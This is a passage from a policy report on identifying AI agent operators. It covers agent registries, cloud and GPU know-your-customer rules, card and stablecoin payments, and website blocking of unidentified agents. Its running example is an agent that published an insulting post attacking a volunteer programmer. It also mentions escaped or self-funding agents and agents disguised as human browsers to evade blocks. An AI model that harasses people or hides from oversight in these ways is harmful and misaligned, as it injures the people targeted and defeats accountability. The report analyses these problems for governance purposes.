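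Far fewer entries lead to anything usable. Xiong and colleagues found a valid file listing at least one service for 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, or roughly 12,000 agents (7%) in total. Their abstract describes the services as live, but they counted any valid file that declared one, so the number of working agents could be lower. Some agents with non-standard files might also work. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, found that only 67 of the first 10,000 entries on Ethereum listed a service. Jin and colleagues found that 20,922 of their entries, about 5%, advertised a service using MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools.

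People rarely came back to finish an entry. On Ethereum, 53% of entries never had a link to a file, and registrants who added one later nearly always did so within a day. This is some evidence that people leave things as they first set them up, but it is weak evidence about ordinary users because a few registrants created entries in bulk. The first 10,000 entries belonged to 394 wallets, and ten of those wallets held more than half.

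The pattern is different on BNB Smart Chain, where about 265,000 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each. *Web3 x AI Agents* describes this as consistent with people opening many wallets to collect free tokens from promotions. Bulk registration can also be innocent. An account associated with Nookplot, an agent platform, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

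The registry also lets people rate agents, but the ratings may not help a stranger tell real entries from empty ones. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Raising a typical agent's average above 90 out of 100 cost less than six cents. Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated because their wallets had a common source of funds, though this test may catch some unconnected people, such as customers of the same exchange.

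The ERC-8004 figures show that a free and open registry can attract many entries without identifying many agents. They don't show what share of the world's agents have registered, because nobody has counted the rest. They also don't show how well a registry that checks its members' identities would work. An ERC-8004 entry leads to a wallet, which may have no name attached, and the owner can transfer the entry to someone else. If MJ Rathbun's operator had registered, the entry might have led Shambaugh only to another pseudonym.

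*Web3 x AI Agents* recommends making registration cost something, for example through a deposit that the registrant could lose, and requiring reviewers to prove that they are distinct people. A deposit would probably remove many empty entries, but it would also deter hobbyists with harmless agents.

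## Can cloud hosts and GPU renters enforce identification?

A public register can't constrain people who never join it, but companies that rent out computers can turn them away. Many operators rent a small server for the framework, a more powerful machine for an open-weight model, or both. The powerful machines contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic when a model runs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, notes that an agent calling a vendor's model can run from a consumer laptop, while an agent that runs its own model needs the hardware for it. Checks on GPU rental would therefore most affect people who want to run an open-weight model but don't own a machine that can.

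### What a host can see

A host knows a good deal about its customers from billing them. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, that cloud companies already measure how much computing power each customer uses. The host also has the customer's sign-up details, and it can record which network addresses the rented machine contacts and how much data it exchanges with them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that hosts can distinguish training a large model from inference (running a finished one), using information they mostly have already.

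These records don't show what an agent is doing. A machine that contacts GitHub every few minutes might be running MJ Rathbun or an ordinary program that tests code, and encryption hides the content of the traffic. The host could read the machine's memory, but few businesses would rent from a company that did so routinely. Some customers use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or sealed off from the host even while the chip is processing it.

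*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests a compromise for customers who use a model the cloud company runs. An automated monitor would keep and inspect logs only when it found strong signs of a particular kind of misuse. For customers who rent hardware and run their own model, monitoring content might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, according to the paper.

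Identification doesn't require any of that, however. If an agent attacks someone from a rented machine, the service under attack sees a network address that belongs to the host. An investigator with legal authority can ask the host who was renting the machine then. The host can answer without having read any prompts, but it needs the customer's real name. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), companies and others who commented on its plans said that cloud hosts had no uniform practice but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. The payment is often the better clue, because an email address proves very little.

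### A proposal made for large training runs

KYC for compute started as a way to find out who was training the most powerful models. Heim and Egan proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers whose use of AI chips passed a high threshold, watch for fraud, and refuse large amounts of computing power to organisations on a US government blacklist. They supported an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run, taken from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. No model at the time had needed that much.

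They preferred this to relying on export controls alone because a chip's seller loses control of it after the sale, while a host can cut off a customer at any time. They also expected some customers to stay under the threshold by splitting a job among several hosts, so they proposed that hosts compare lists of customers who were close to it, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names the lists share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a customer refused by one host can similarly spread the work over other hosts or countries.

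An agent is much harder to find this way because it uses so little computing power. A model performs very roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a 30-billion-parameter model performs about 60 billion per token. A busy agent processing 10 million tokens a day would use about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations in a year. It would take more than 450,000 such agents running for a year to reach 10²⁶. Even if the model had a trillion parameters and used all of them for every token, which most models of that size don't, it would take nearly 14,000 agents.

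An agent's inference also looks like ordinary use to a host. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few large, identifiable customers who commit to long training runs with the huge number of small inference requests, many of them sent by software. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considers whether a host could spot misuse from an unusual amount of inference, for example when someone uses AI to search for weaknesses in code. It concludes that such use may not be exceptional enough to stand out. An agent that writes one insulting blog post uses much less inference, so a host would not detect it this way.

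A host that wanted to identify agent operators would therefore have to drop the threshold and check every customer, as banks do. This is possible, but Heim and Egan proposed a different policy. They chose a high threshold to spare smaller developers and cloud companies the burden, and they excluded cloud services that don't involve advanced AI chips, which they thought were probably the majority. A server that runs OpenClaw while a vendor runs the model would usually be excluded too.

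### What US rules require

The US government proposed to check cloud customers' identities regardless of how much computing power they used. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace the idea to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules on identifying foreign cloud customers. The effort stalled after industry objected. President Biden's 2023 order revived it and added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

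The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed in January 2024 would have reached many agent operators. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. Only the duty to report training depended on the size of the model. The identity checks covered any rented machine on which customers could install their own software, including cheap virtual servers and free trials. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a host would have had to obtain the following:

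- a full legal name, a street address and the places where the customer would use the service
- the means of payment, which might be a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the network addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times

The host would have had to verify the customer's identity and keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Those records would have been almost exactly what an investigator with a network address and a time needed.

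However, American customers were exempt, and the definition of a "US person" included anyone located in the United States. A host would have had to take reasonable care to establish that a customer was a US person, but would then have had no other duties for that customer. If MJ Rathbun's operator had been an American renting a server, the rule might have added little to what the host already knew. A rule extending the checks to Americans would be simple to draft, but it would require ordinary people to show identification to rent a small server for a personal website.

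Some commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that malicious users knew how to avoid verification. The bureau reported that foreign hackers moved quickly from one rented machine to another and used foreign resellers who might not record identities. The rule would have made US hosts responsible for their resellers' checks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which argued in 2024 that know-your-customer checks for cloud companies were incompatible with privacy rules. The bureau thought that the customer information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions.

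Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024. The department missed that date, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although the identity checks drew on an earlier order of his. Biden's order only told the department to propose identity checks for cloud companies, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as having imposed them.

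The remote access rule that did take effect has a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it in November as a way to stop companies from getting around export controls by using chips in other countries' data centres. The rule came into force on 19 November, with public comments open until January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

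"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, while an agent with a trillion-parameter model can run on eight. Morrison Foerster advises data centres to review how they check their customers, and some will probably ask more customers where their parent company is, but that would not tell a host which person was running an agent.

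*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that two House members introduced an even lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

### Large clouds, small rental markets and model hosts

A rule on hosts would be easiest to enforce against the largest ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the $180 billion world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. These companies have compliance departments and a lot to lose by defying a government. But an operator who needs only one machine can rent it from any of the smaller companies that make up the rest of the market, including foreign hosts outside the rule. Rules for a few large companies might be enough if agents needed as much computing power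 as a large training run.

Identification is especially hard to enforce in GPU rental markets such as Vast.ai, where individuals and small businesses rent out their own machines by the hour and the site matches them with customers. The machine's owner may know nothing about the renter, so the site would have to do the checking. The 2024 proposal defined a US provider as any US person offering such a service. Read literally, that would include a student who rents out a gaming computer overnight. However, the proposal allowed a reseller to adopt the original provider's checks by agreement, and a similar arrangement might let everyone on a site rely on one check by the company that runs it.

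A rule requiring GPU rental sites to identify their customers would help because a rental site is a business with a bank account and can't easily hide from the government of the country where it operates. Sites are unlikely to ask for passports voluntarily, since they would lose customers to competitors that don't. A law covering every site in a country would at least put the honest ones on equal terms.

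Companies such as Fireworks AI, which serve open-weight models by the call, can more easily identify agents because they handle the prompts and answers. An agent's calls are fairly easy to recognise because they usually contain a description of its tools and the results of its earlier actions. A host could therefore ask for identification from customers who run agents but not from those who just want a document summarised. Companies that rent out bare machines can't make that distinction without inspecting what runs on them.

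The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered these companies' customers. It applied to services on which customers can install software of their choice, and someone who sends prompts to a model that another company runs can't do that. Commenters had disagreed about whether to include other kinds of cloud service. If the company serving the model rents machines from a large cloud, the cloud's records would name that company, not the person running the agent. OpenRouter adds another company to the chain because it passes its customers' calls on to other hosts. Investigators would have to trace the agent's user from one company to the next, and a customer who resold access would add another step.

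### What an operator can run at home

An operator can avoid all of these companies by buying a suitable machine. The main constraint is memory, because a model runs at a reasonable speed only if its parameters fit in memory that the processor can read quickly. A model's file size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. Developers often publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Users can shrink the file by rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

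| Model size | 16 bits per parameter | 8 bits per parameter | 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

At 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 GB, so it fits on one high-end consumer graphics card, which typically has 24 or 32 GB. The model also needs memory for each token in the conversation, because it stores intermediate results to avoid calculating them again. If a model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, a token takes up about 0.26 MB and a 32,000-token conversation takes up 8.4 GB. Together with the parameters, that nearly fills a 24 GB card. Agents tend to have long conversations, since every web page or file they open adds to the total, so an operator with a 24 GB card may have to limit how much of the conversation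 the agent keeps in memory. Many newer models store less per token.

A trillion-parameter model needs 21 of those 24 GB cards for its parameters alone. A server with eight 80 GB data-centre chips has enough memory, but costs far more than most hobbyists would spend. A computer with a very large amount of ordinary memory is cheaper. It is also slower, but many of the largest open models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.5, for example, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion at a time. That might be fast enough for someone who can leave an agent to work on a task overnight.

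The larger models are considerably better agents. Developers' figures from around the start of 2026 give a rough idea of the gap in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, GLM-4.7-Flash, which has about 30 billion parameters, solved 59% of the problems. Kimi K2.5 solved 77% and Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best closed models, solved 81%. Developers have since released stronger models of all three kinds, so these scores show roughly how much size matters but are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The gap may be wider on longer jobs, where an agent has more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from.

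If every host checked identity, an operator who refused to be identified and could afford only a graphics card would therefore have to run a noticeably worse agent. How much protection this gives depends on the harm. Breaking into a well-defended company may take the best model available, whereas a 30-billion-parameter model can easily write 1,100 hostile words about a volunteer programmer. Small models also keep improving, and nobody can recall the ones people have already downloaded.

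*Beyond Training* cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models have made control through computing power partly obsolete, because people are no longer limited to a few cloud companies for running them. "Partly" seems right. A privately owned machine is enough for one agent with a modest model, but someone who wants to run thousands of agents at once, or a trillion-parameter model at full speed, will usually find it much easier to rent.

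### Controls built into chips

If a host can't see the machine, the chip might be able to enforce identification. *Beyond Training* also cites Gomes, who argues that restricting access to open-weight models without governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Heim and Egan describe controls that manufacturers would build into chips and that could restrict who uses them and for what. For instance, a chip might slow down unless it received a new signed permit from its maker every month, and the maker could limit permits to owners it had identified.

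That would link a chip to an owner without showing which agent took a given action. A graphics card does similar arithmetic whether its model is writing a school essay or a threat, and nothing in the agent's messages would show which card produced them. For attribution, the chip would have to sign something sent with the agent's requests, and websites would have to require that signature. Otherwise the operator could leave it out, just as they can remove a framework's label. A permit alone could still help a government disable stolen or smuggled chips, which is closer to the purpose of export controls.

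Permits for consumer cards would also require millions of people who play games or edit video to register their computers. A government could more easily start with data-centre chips, which have fewer buyers and are expensive enough that buyers would tolerate some paperwork. Those chips mostly belong to companies that the government could regulate as hosts even without permits.

Controls that must be built into chips during production can't be applied to chips already in use. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that no mechanism existed to influence a chip's use after export, and that built-in controls were still being researched. Nvidia has sold consumer cards with 24 GB of memory since at least 2020. Their owners can keep running 30-billion-parameter models until the cards wear out, and can switch to a better model of the same size whenever one is published.

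## Can payment companies enforce identification?

An operator who owns a suitable graphics card can run an agent without a hosting provider, but the agent still needs money to buy anything. Banks already have to identify their customers, so a payment can be traced to a name, while a network address often can't. How well this works depends on how the agent pays.

### A purchase by card

Suppose an agent buys a $60 keyboard from an online shop. The agent gives card details to the shop, which sends them to its acquirer, the bank that handles the shop's card payments. The acquirer passes a request through a card network, such as Mastercard or Visa, to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds.

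Both networks have built ways to mark such a purchase as an agent's. When Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay, which the two Australian banks use, it said agents would have to register and pass verification before they could pay. A registered agent pays with a token in place of the card number, as phones do for contactless payments. The cardholder controls what the agent may buy.

Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol that October, which marks the agent earlier, when it visits the shop's website. To take part, a developer must get Visa's approval, meet its certification and security requirements, and enter the agent in a registry that Visa uses to validate signatures. The agent then signs its messages to the shop. According to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, the messages show that the agent is there to view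 or buy a particular product and whether its user already has an account with the shop. They can also carry payment details.

A company that sells a shopping agent can meet these conditions, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home is unlikely to go through a certification programme to buy a keyboard. Mastercard offers a simpler sign-up that lets developers who use its toolkit identify their own agents, but signing up is voluntary.

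The schemes also seem to be at an early stage. PaymentsJournal reported in 2025 that Mastercard planned to open Agent Pay to all its US cardholders by that year's holiday season. In July 2026, *The Mills Review* still described both networks as piloting agent payments (Mills, 2026). Sheldon Mills wrote the review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK.

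### An agent with its owner's card number

An agent that can use a web browser doesn't need either scheme, because it can type its owner's card number into the checkout page as the owner would. The shop might notice that the visitor's clicks look automated, but the acquirer, the network and the issuer see only an ordinary online purchase.

Mills found that UK rules do not define an agent's identity or require firms to verify it, and that the UK has no register of the people who operate agents. A firm that receives a payment from an agent therefore has no verified identity for the agent and cannot tell it from an impersonator.

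The card issuer does check a customer's identity when the customer opens an account, so if MJ Rathbun had bought something with its operator's own card, the issuer could have given an investigator the operator's name. The missing label would matter more in a dispute. If the cardholder says they never ordered a keyboard, the issuer can't easily tell whether a thief used the card, the agent misunderstood its instructions, or the cardholder changed their mind. If an agent uses somebody else's card or account, the name on it won't identify the operator.

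A card network could forbid agents to use plain card numbers, but it would have trouble detecting the ones that did. Liability may be a better incentive to register agents. Mills argues that if a financial firm can't tell who would pay for an agent's mistake, it will probably ask the customer to confirm each step. Registering the agent could then save its owner a lot of interruptions. The owner of an unregistered agent could still approve each purchase, and then a known person would at least have agreed to it.

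The review recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for agents in finance. An agent would need valid instructions from its user, a mandate that firms could check and the user could revoke, and a link to an identity. Mills sets out four ways to develop the framework: a protocol for trusted agents, standards within the FCA's existing work on financial data sharing, international principles, or a protocol shared with other UK regulators. He prefers the second but admits that agents may spread faster than the standards. He also says that agent identity depends on a good way to identify people online. Digital identity is so useful in Estonia and India because nearly everyone there has it, but the review does not propose a system for the UK.

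The FCA's leadership will decide which of these recommendations to adopt. In its summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to review within three to six months which activities it regulates. The aim is mainly to let people delegate more to agents safely. The proposals do not include a mandatory register that would catch operators who want to stay hidden.

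### A payment from a wallet

Card payments are a poor fit for many of the things that agents might buy from one another. A common card-processing charge is 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to Jin and colleagues, so a tenth-of-a-cent request for data would cost about 300 times its price to process. The x402 protocol is a way to make such small payments with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. It takes its name from 402, a long-neglected web code meaning "Payment Required". A purchase works as follows:

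1. The agent asks a web server for some data. The server replies with the code 402, a price and an address to pay.
2. The agent's software signs an authorisation for that amount with the secret key to its cryptocurrency wallet.
3. A facilitator, a service that handles these payments, submits the signed authorisation to a blockchain and pays the network's fee.
4. The blockchain records the transfer from the agent's address to the seller's, and the server supplies the data.

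None of these four steps requires a name. The seller learns a wallet address, and the signature proves only that the payer has its key. Anyone can create a new key for free. If the operator holds the key, the wallet is unhosted, and no company has checked who owns it. Some agents use wallets that a company manages, and that company may know its customer, but the payment record doesn't show which kind of wallet the agent used.

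Visa's registry might eventually supply an identity. Electronic Payments International's *Visa introduces framework* reports that Visa is working with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase to make its agent protocol compatible with x402.

Facilitators look like a possible chokepoint. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest one handled 64% of x402 payments on the Base blockchain. If it refused unidentified wallets, most current payments would have to come from identified wallets or go another way. Going another way would be fairly easy, because the protocol is open to other facilitators and an agent can also send coins directly to a seller. It is also unclear which regulator would impose such a rule. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes of a June meeting, records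 the view that companies are building these systems largely outside existing payments regulation.

### How much of this activity is real

The industry's own counts of agent payments range from tens to hundreds of millions. If these were independent agents buying things, a large economy of unidentified agents would already exist. Ling and colleagues tested this using payment records on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted transfers of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, that used the kind of authorisation x402 relies on and came through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

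Detecting faked trading was harder because nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment. One person can own thousands of wallets and pay one from another. The usual signs of faked trading, such as identical small amounts sent at regular intervals, don't help much because a genuine agent paying a fixed price for data behaves the same way. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's group of wallets. They grouped wallets that had the same unusual source of funds or improbably similar addresses, then traced where the money went after sellers received it.

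| What the records show | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and seller were in one linked group, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the seller was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves, then stopped within the same two seconds. In another case, somebody put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. High counts can improve a service's ranking or help promote a token, and they cost almost nothing to produce. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million payments.

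Only the first category is proven to be manufactured. A company that manages many customers' wallets could produce the internal pattern while serving real people. Only $187,861 of the unattributed money demonstrably reached a service advertised in the main x402 catalogue, but sellers outside that catalogue may also be genuine. The real independent economy on Base was therefore worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million over the nine months, which is small even at the upper end.

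Ling and colleagues counted payments on Solana, another blockchain, separately because it lacks the marker they used on Base. They found 49.5 million payments worth $9 million, which they treat as an upper limit.

In August 2026, Jin and colleagues collected a different set of records, covering 30 days on Base. They counted 11.64 million payments worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They used a shorter list of facilitators than Ling and colleagues, so the two totals can't simply be added together or treated as points in the same series. Jin and colleagues interpret the pattern as repeated purchases of small services. That may be right for some of the payments, but five times as many sellers as buyers is odd for a market, and a wallet that receives money isn't necessarily a separate business.

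x402 gives unidentified agents a way to pay, but so far few independent customers seem to use it. Clifford Chance also reports that x402's volumes had fallen materially by June. Better services could increase use quickly, since the payment system already works.

The same research shows that wallets are less private than they look. Every payment stays on a public record, and Ling and colleagues could link large groups of wallets without anyone's cooperation. They traced the first money sent to the three self-paying wallets to two exchanges, Binance and Gate. An investigator with legal authority could ask those companies whose accounts sent it.

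### Exchanges and coin issuers

Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, are the main place where a wallet can be linked to a named person. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Under these standards, an exchange must identify its customers and should record the sender and recipient even when a customer pays an unhosted wallet. If an operator buys $50 of USDC at a compliant exchange and sends it to an agent's wallet, the exchange will have a record of both the operator and the wallet.

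FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (March 2026) explains that FATF standards place duties on intermediaries and generally not on individuals. A payment between two unhosted wallets has no intermediary, so nobody has to identify the parties or report anything suspicious. An exchange may see the first transfer but lose track of the money after it passes through several more wallets. Some exchanges, particularly in weakly regulated countries, don't check customers properly.

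FATF doesn't know how large this gap is. It previously tried to measure payments between unhosted wallets but reached no definitive figure because the data companies it consulted disagreed too much. It reports cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods with stablecoins without first converting them to ordinary money, but says information on wider use for purchases is limited. An agent that earned stablecoins and spent them directly would likewise not need an exchange.

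Stablecoins have another control that cash lacks. The company that issues a coin can usually program it to reject transfers from particular addresses, which freezes whatever those wallets hold. The issuers of USDC and USDT, another dollar coin, can both do this. They don't need to know who owns a wallet to freeze it, so they could stop an unidentified agent from spending. Freezing a wallet wouldn't identify the operator, though someone who wanted a large sum back might have to come forward.

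Freezing works best against a wallet with a lot of money in it. Police have to notice the wallet and contact the issuer before the agent moves the coins, and they are unlikely to do that for a few dollars. The operator can create another wallet in the meantime. Some coins, such as the stablecoin DAI, have no freeze function. FATF notes that freezes of USDT at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025 may encourage sanctioned Iranian groups to switch to DAI. Copies of a coin that circulate on other blockchains can also weaken the issuer's control.

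An issuer could go further and let a coin move only between addresses on an approved list. FATF describes a Swiss plan in which banks or regulated cryptocurrency companies would identify the owner of each unhosted wallet before adding it to the list. If USDC worked this way, every x402 payment in USDC would be traceable to someone whom a bank or regulated company had identified. Most issuers that restrict addresses block known bad ones instead, and FATF acknowledges that approved lists may drive away people who value their privacy. Those people, and operators avoiding identification, could switch to a coin without such a list.

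A FATF report recommends that countries consider requiring stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze and withdraw coins, to check customers who redeem them for ordinary money, and to use approved or blocked lists where the risk justifies it. It also encourages issuers to give police a contact available day and night. The report is not binding, and relatively few countries have rules specifically for stablecoins. It doesn't call for a general ban on unhosted wallets, though it notes that some places refuse licences to platforms that allow transfers to them.

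### Which harms need a payment

All of these checks depend on money changing hands, and some of the harms that worry people about agents don't require it.

| Harm | Does the agent have to pay or be paid? | Where a payment might lead to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing someone on free services | No | The bill for a vendor's model or a rented machine, if there is one |
| Breaking into a computer | Usually not | The same bills, or the sale of stolen data |
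| Fraud or extortion | It has to receive money | The account that receives it, or the exchange that cashes it out |
| Buying illegal or dangerous goods | Usually | The card issuer, or the exchange that sold the coins |
| Running thousands of copies | Yes, unless the operator owns enough machines | The host's billing records |

MJ Rathbun belongs in the first row. It published its attack through a free account, so no bank or card network was involved in the dispute. The only payments that might have identified its operator were probably those to the model companies.

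Payment checks are more promising against fraud, because thieves usually want money they can spend. In a bank transfer, the receiving bank should know who owns the account. With stablecoins, the best time to identify someone may be when they try to cash out. FATF finds that criminals often use unlicensed brokers for this, so the checks make fraud less convenient but don't block every way to cash out.

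The hardest case involving money is the self-funding agent imagined in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Such an agent could sell its work for stablecoins and use them to rent computing power, without a bank, a card or an exchange. The stablecoin's issuer could freeze the agent's wallet if someone reported it, but only the host providing the computing power could ask for a name before the agent started running.

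## Does refusing or slowing unidentified agents make operators identify them?

An agent that acts on the web has to use somebody's website, even if its operator owns the hardware and never pays for anything. The website can treat agents without identifiers worse than others, or refuse them all, a policy known as default-deny. Some large companies already label their agents in return for reliable access. There is much less evidence that people who run their own agents do so, and passing an agent off as a human visitor is often easier.

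### From full access to refusal

| Response | What an unidentified agent gets | What its operator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The same as any visitor | Nothing |
| Rate limit | A few requests a minute | Wait, or spread the requests over several network addresses |
| Extra checks | A puzzle or a code sent by phone | Let the agent try it, or step in by hand |
| Fee | Access after a small payment | Pay, perhaps from an unhosted wallet |
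| Read-only access | Pages to read, but no way to post, buy or change anything | Post somewhere else |
| Refusal | Nothing | Identify the agent, disguise it or give up |

Operators who identify their agents aren't guaranteed better treatment. Akamai, which delivers and protects other companies' websites as Cloudflare does, lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block a bot whose signature is valid. If GitHub had given unidentified agents read-only access, the agent MJ Rathbun could have read matplotlib's code but not proposed a change to it. It could still have published an insulting post on another site.

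### When identifying an agent pays

Suppose a service refuses unidentified agents, gives identified ones full access, and bans any disguised agent that it catches. Full access is worth *V* to the operator. An identifier costs *c* to obtain, and *e* is what the operator would pay to avoid being traceable. A disguise costs *d* and works with probability *p*. Identifying the agent is then worth *V* − *c* − *e*, and disguising it is worth *pV* − *d*, so the operator does better by identifying it if

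(1 − *p*)*V* + *d* > *c* + *e*.

As an invented example, suppose access is worth $10 a month to an operator. Identifying the agent costs $1 for the identifier and $2 in exposure, which leaves $7. A disguise costs $1, so it leaves $8 on average if it works 90% of the time. If it works only 70% of the time, it leaves $6, and the operator would gain more by identifying the agent. An operator who would pay $20 to stay hidden would still choose the disguise.

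The formula doesn't include how a service treats openly unidentified agents. Refusing these agents instead of rate-limiting them gives operators more reason to stop running them, but it doesn't make identification more attractive relative to disguise. To do that, a service has to catch more disguised agents, treat identified ones better, or accept an identifier that is cheaper or reveals less.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes the same choice less formally. Some large operators accept being identified in exchange for predictable access. Others avoid it because they expect to be blocked, want anonymity or are acting for end users. OpenAI does both. Its ChatGPT Agent signs requests, while its Atlas browser looks like any other browser to websites, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports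 that some companies also argue that an agent working for a user should get the same access as the user. Amazon has sued Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, over a version of this dispute.

A basic disguise takes almost no effort, since OpenClaw's standard tool for reading web pages already imitates Chrome. A site that examines more than the User-Agent may detect the disguise, but won't always. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that a real agent passed itself off as a desktop browser. Bots also pose as AI agents, and at one online marketplace they made 414,210 visits this way to test stolen passwords. A site that wants to reward identified agents therefore has to check their signatures.

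### Who blocks agents, and who signs

Cloudflare's default settings matter because more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited websites use its network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Since July 2025, new sites on the network have blocked crawlers that collect AI training data unless the owner decides otherwise. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare also blocks unverified bots by default. They call the threat of losing trusted status across so many sites "a deterrent with teeth", and it probably does deter a company whose product has to work everywhere.

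In July 2026, Cloudflare stopped treating verification as a reason to let a bot in. A verified bot now gets in only if the site allows its category, such as search or agents acting for people. Each site can block a category everywhere, only on pages with ads, or not at all (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September, new sites would by default block agents on pages with ads. Under that default, an agent that identifies itself is blocked from pages it could load by passing for a human. This may make sense for a publisher who needs people to see the ads, but it gives operators a reason to disguise their agents.

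Many sites don't block bots. DataDome, which sells bot protection, tried ten automated visitors on 21,491 popular sites. All ten got through at 65.3% of the sites, and only 2.4% had full protection (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

Blocking has increased among sites that pay for protection. HUMAN Security (2026), another company that sells such protection, found that its customers blocked 8.2% of agent traffic in April 2026 and nearly 9% in May. The share jumped to 21% in June and was 21.9% in August. Agent traffic grew by 27% in August alone, so blocking had not put people off using agents. These figures include only traffic that HUMAN Security recognised as coming from agents and would miss well-disguised agents.

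Very little agent traffic seems to be signed. A site checks a signature by fetching the agent's public key from a published directory and testing whether the matching secret key signed the request. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found no verified identity disclosure in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it saw between July and September (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). If Arkose counts a signature as verified disclosure, at most 2.3% of the sessions were signed. In May, Comet, Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome produced 86% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed, and all three look like browsers.

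No published series seems to show whether signing rose after blocking began. The index recorded one signing agent at the end of 2025, and by April 2026 Cloudflare could name OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and itself as signing requests from their platforms. That is some growth, but it came before blocking jumped in June, so the jump can't have caused it. Earlier blocking may have contributed. Google describes its own signing as an experiment with some of the agents it hosts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth*. The standard these companies use is still a draft, though an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) group adopted it in September 2026, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*.

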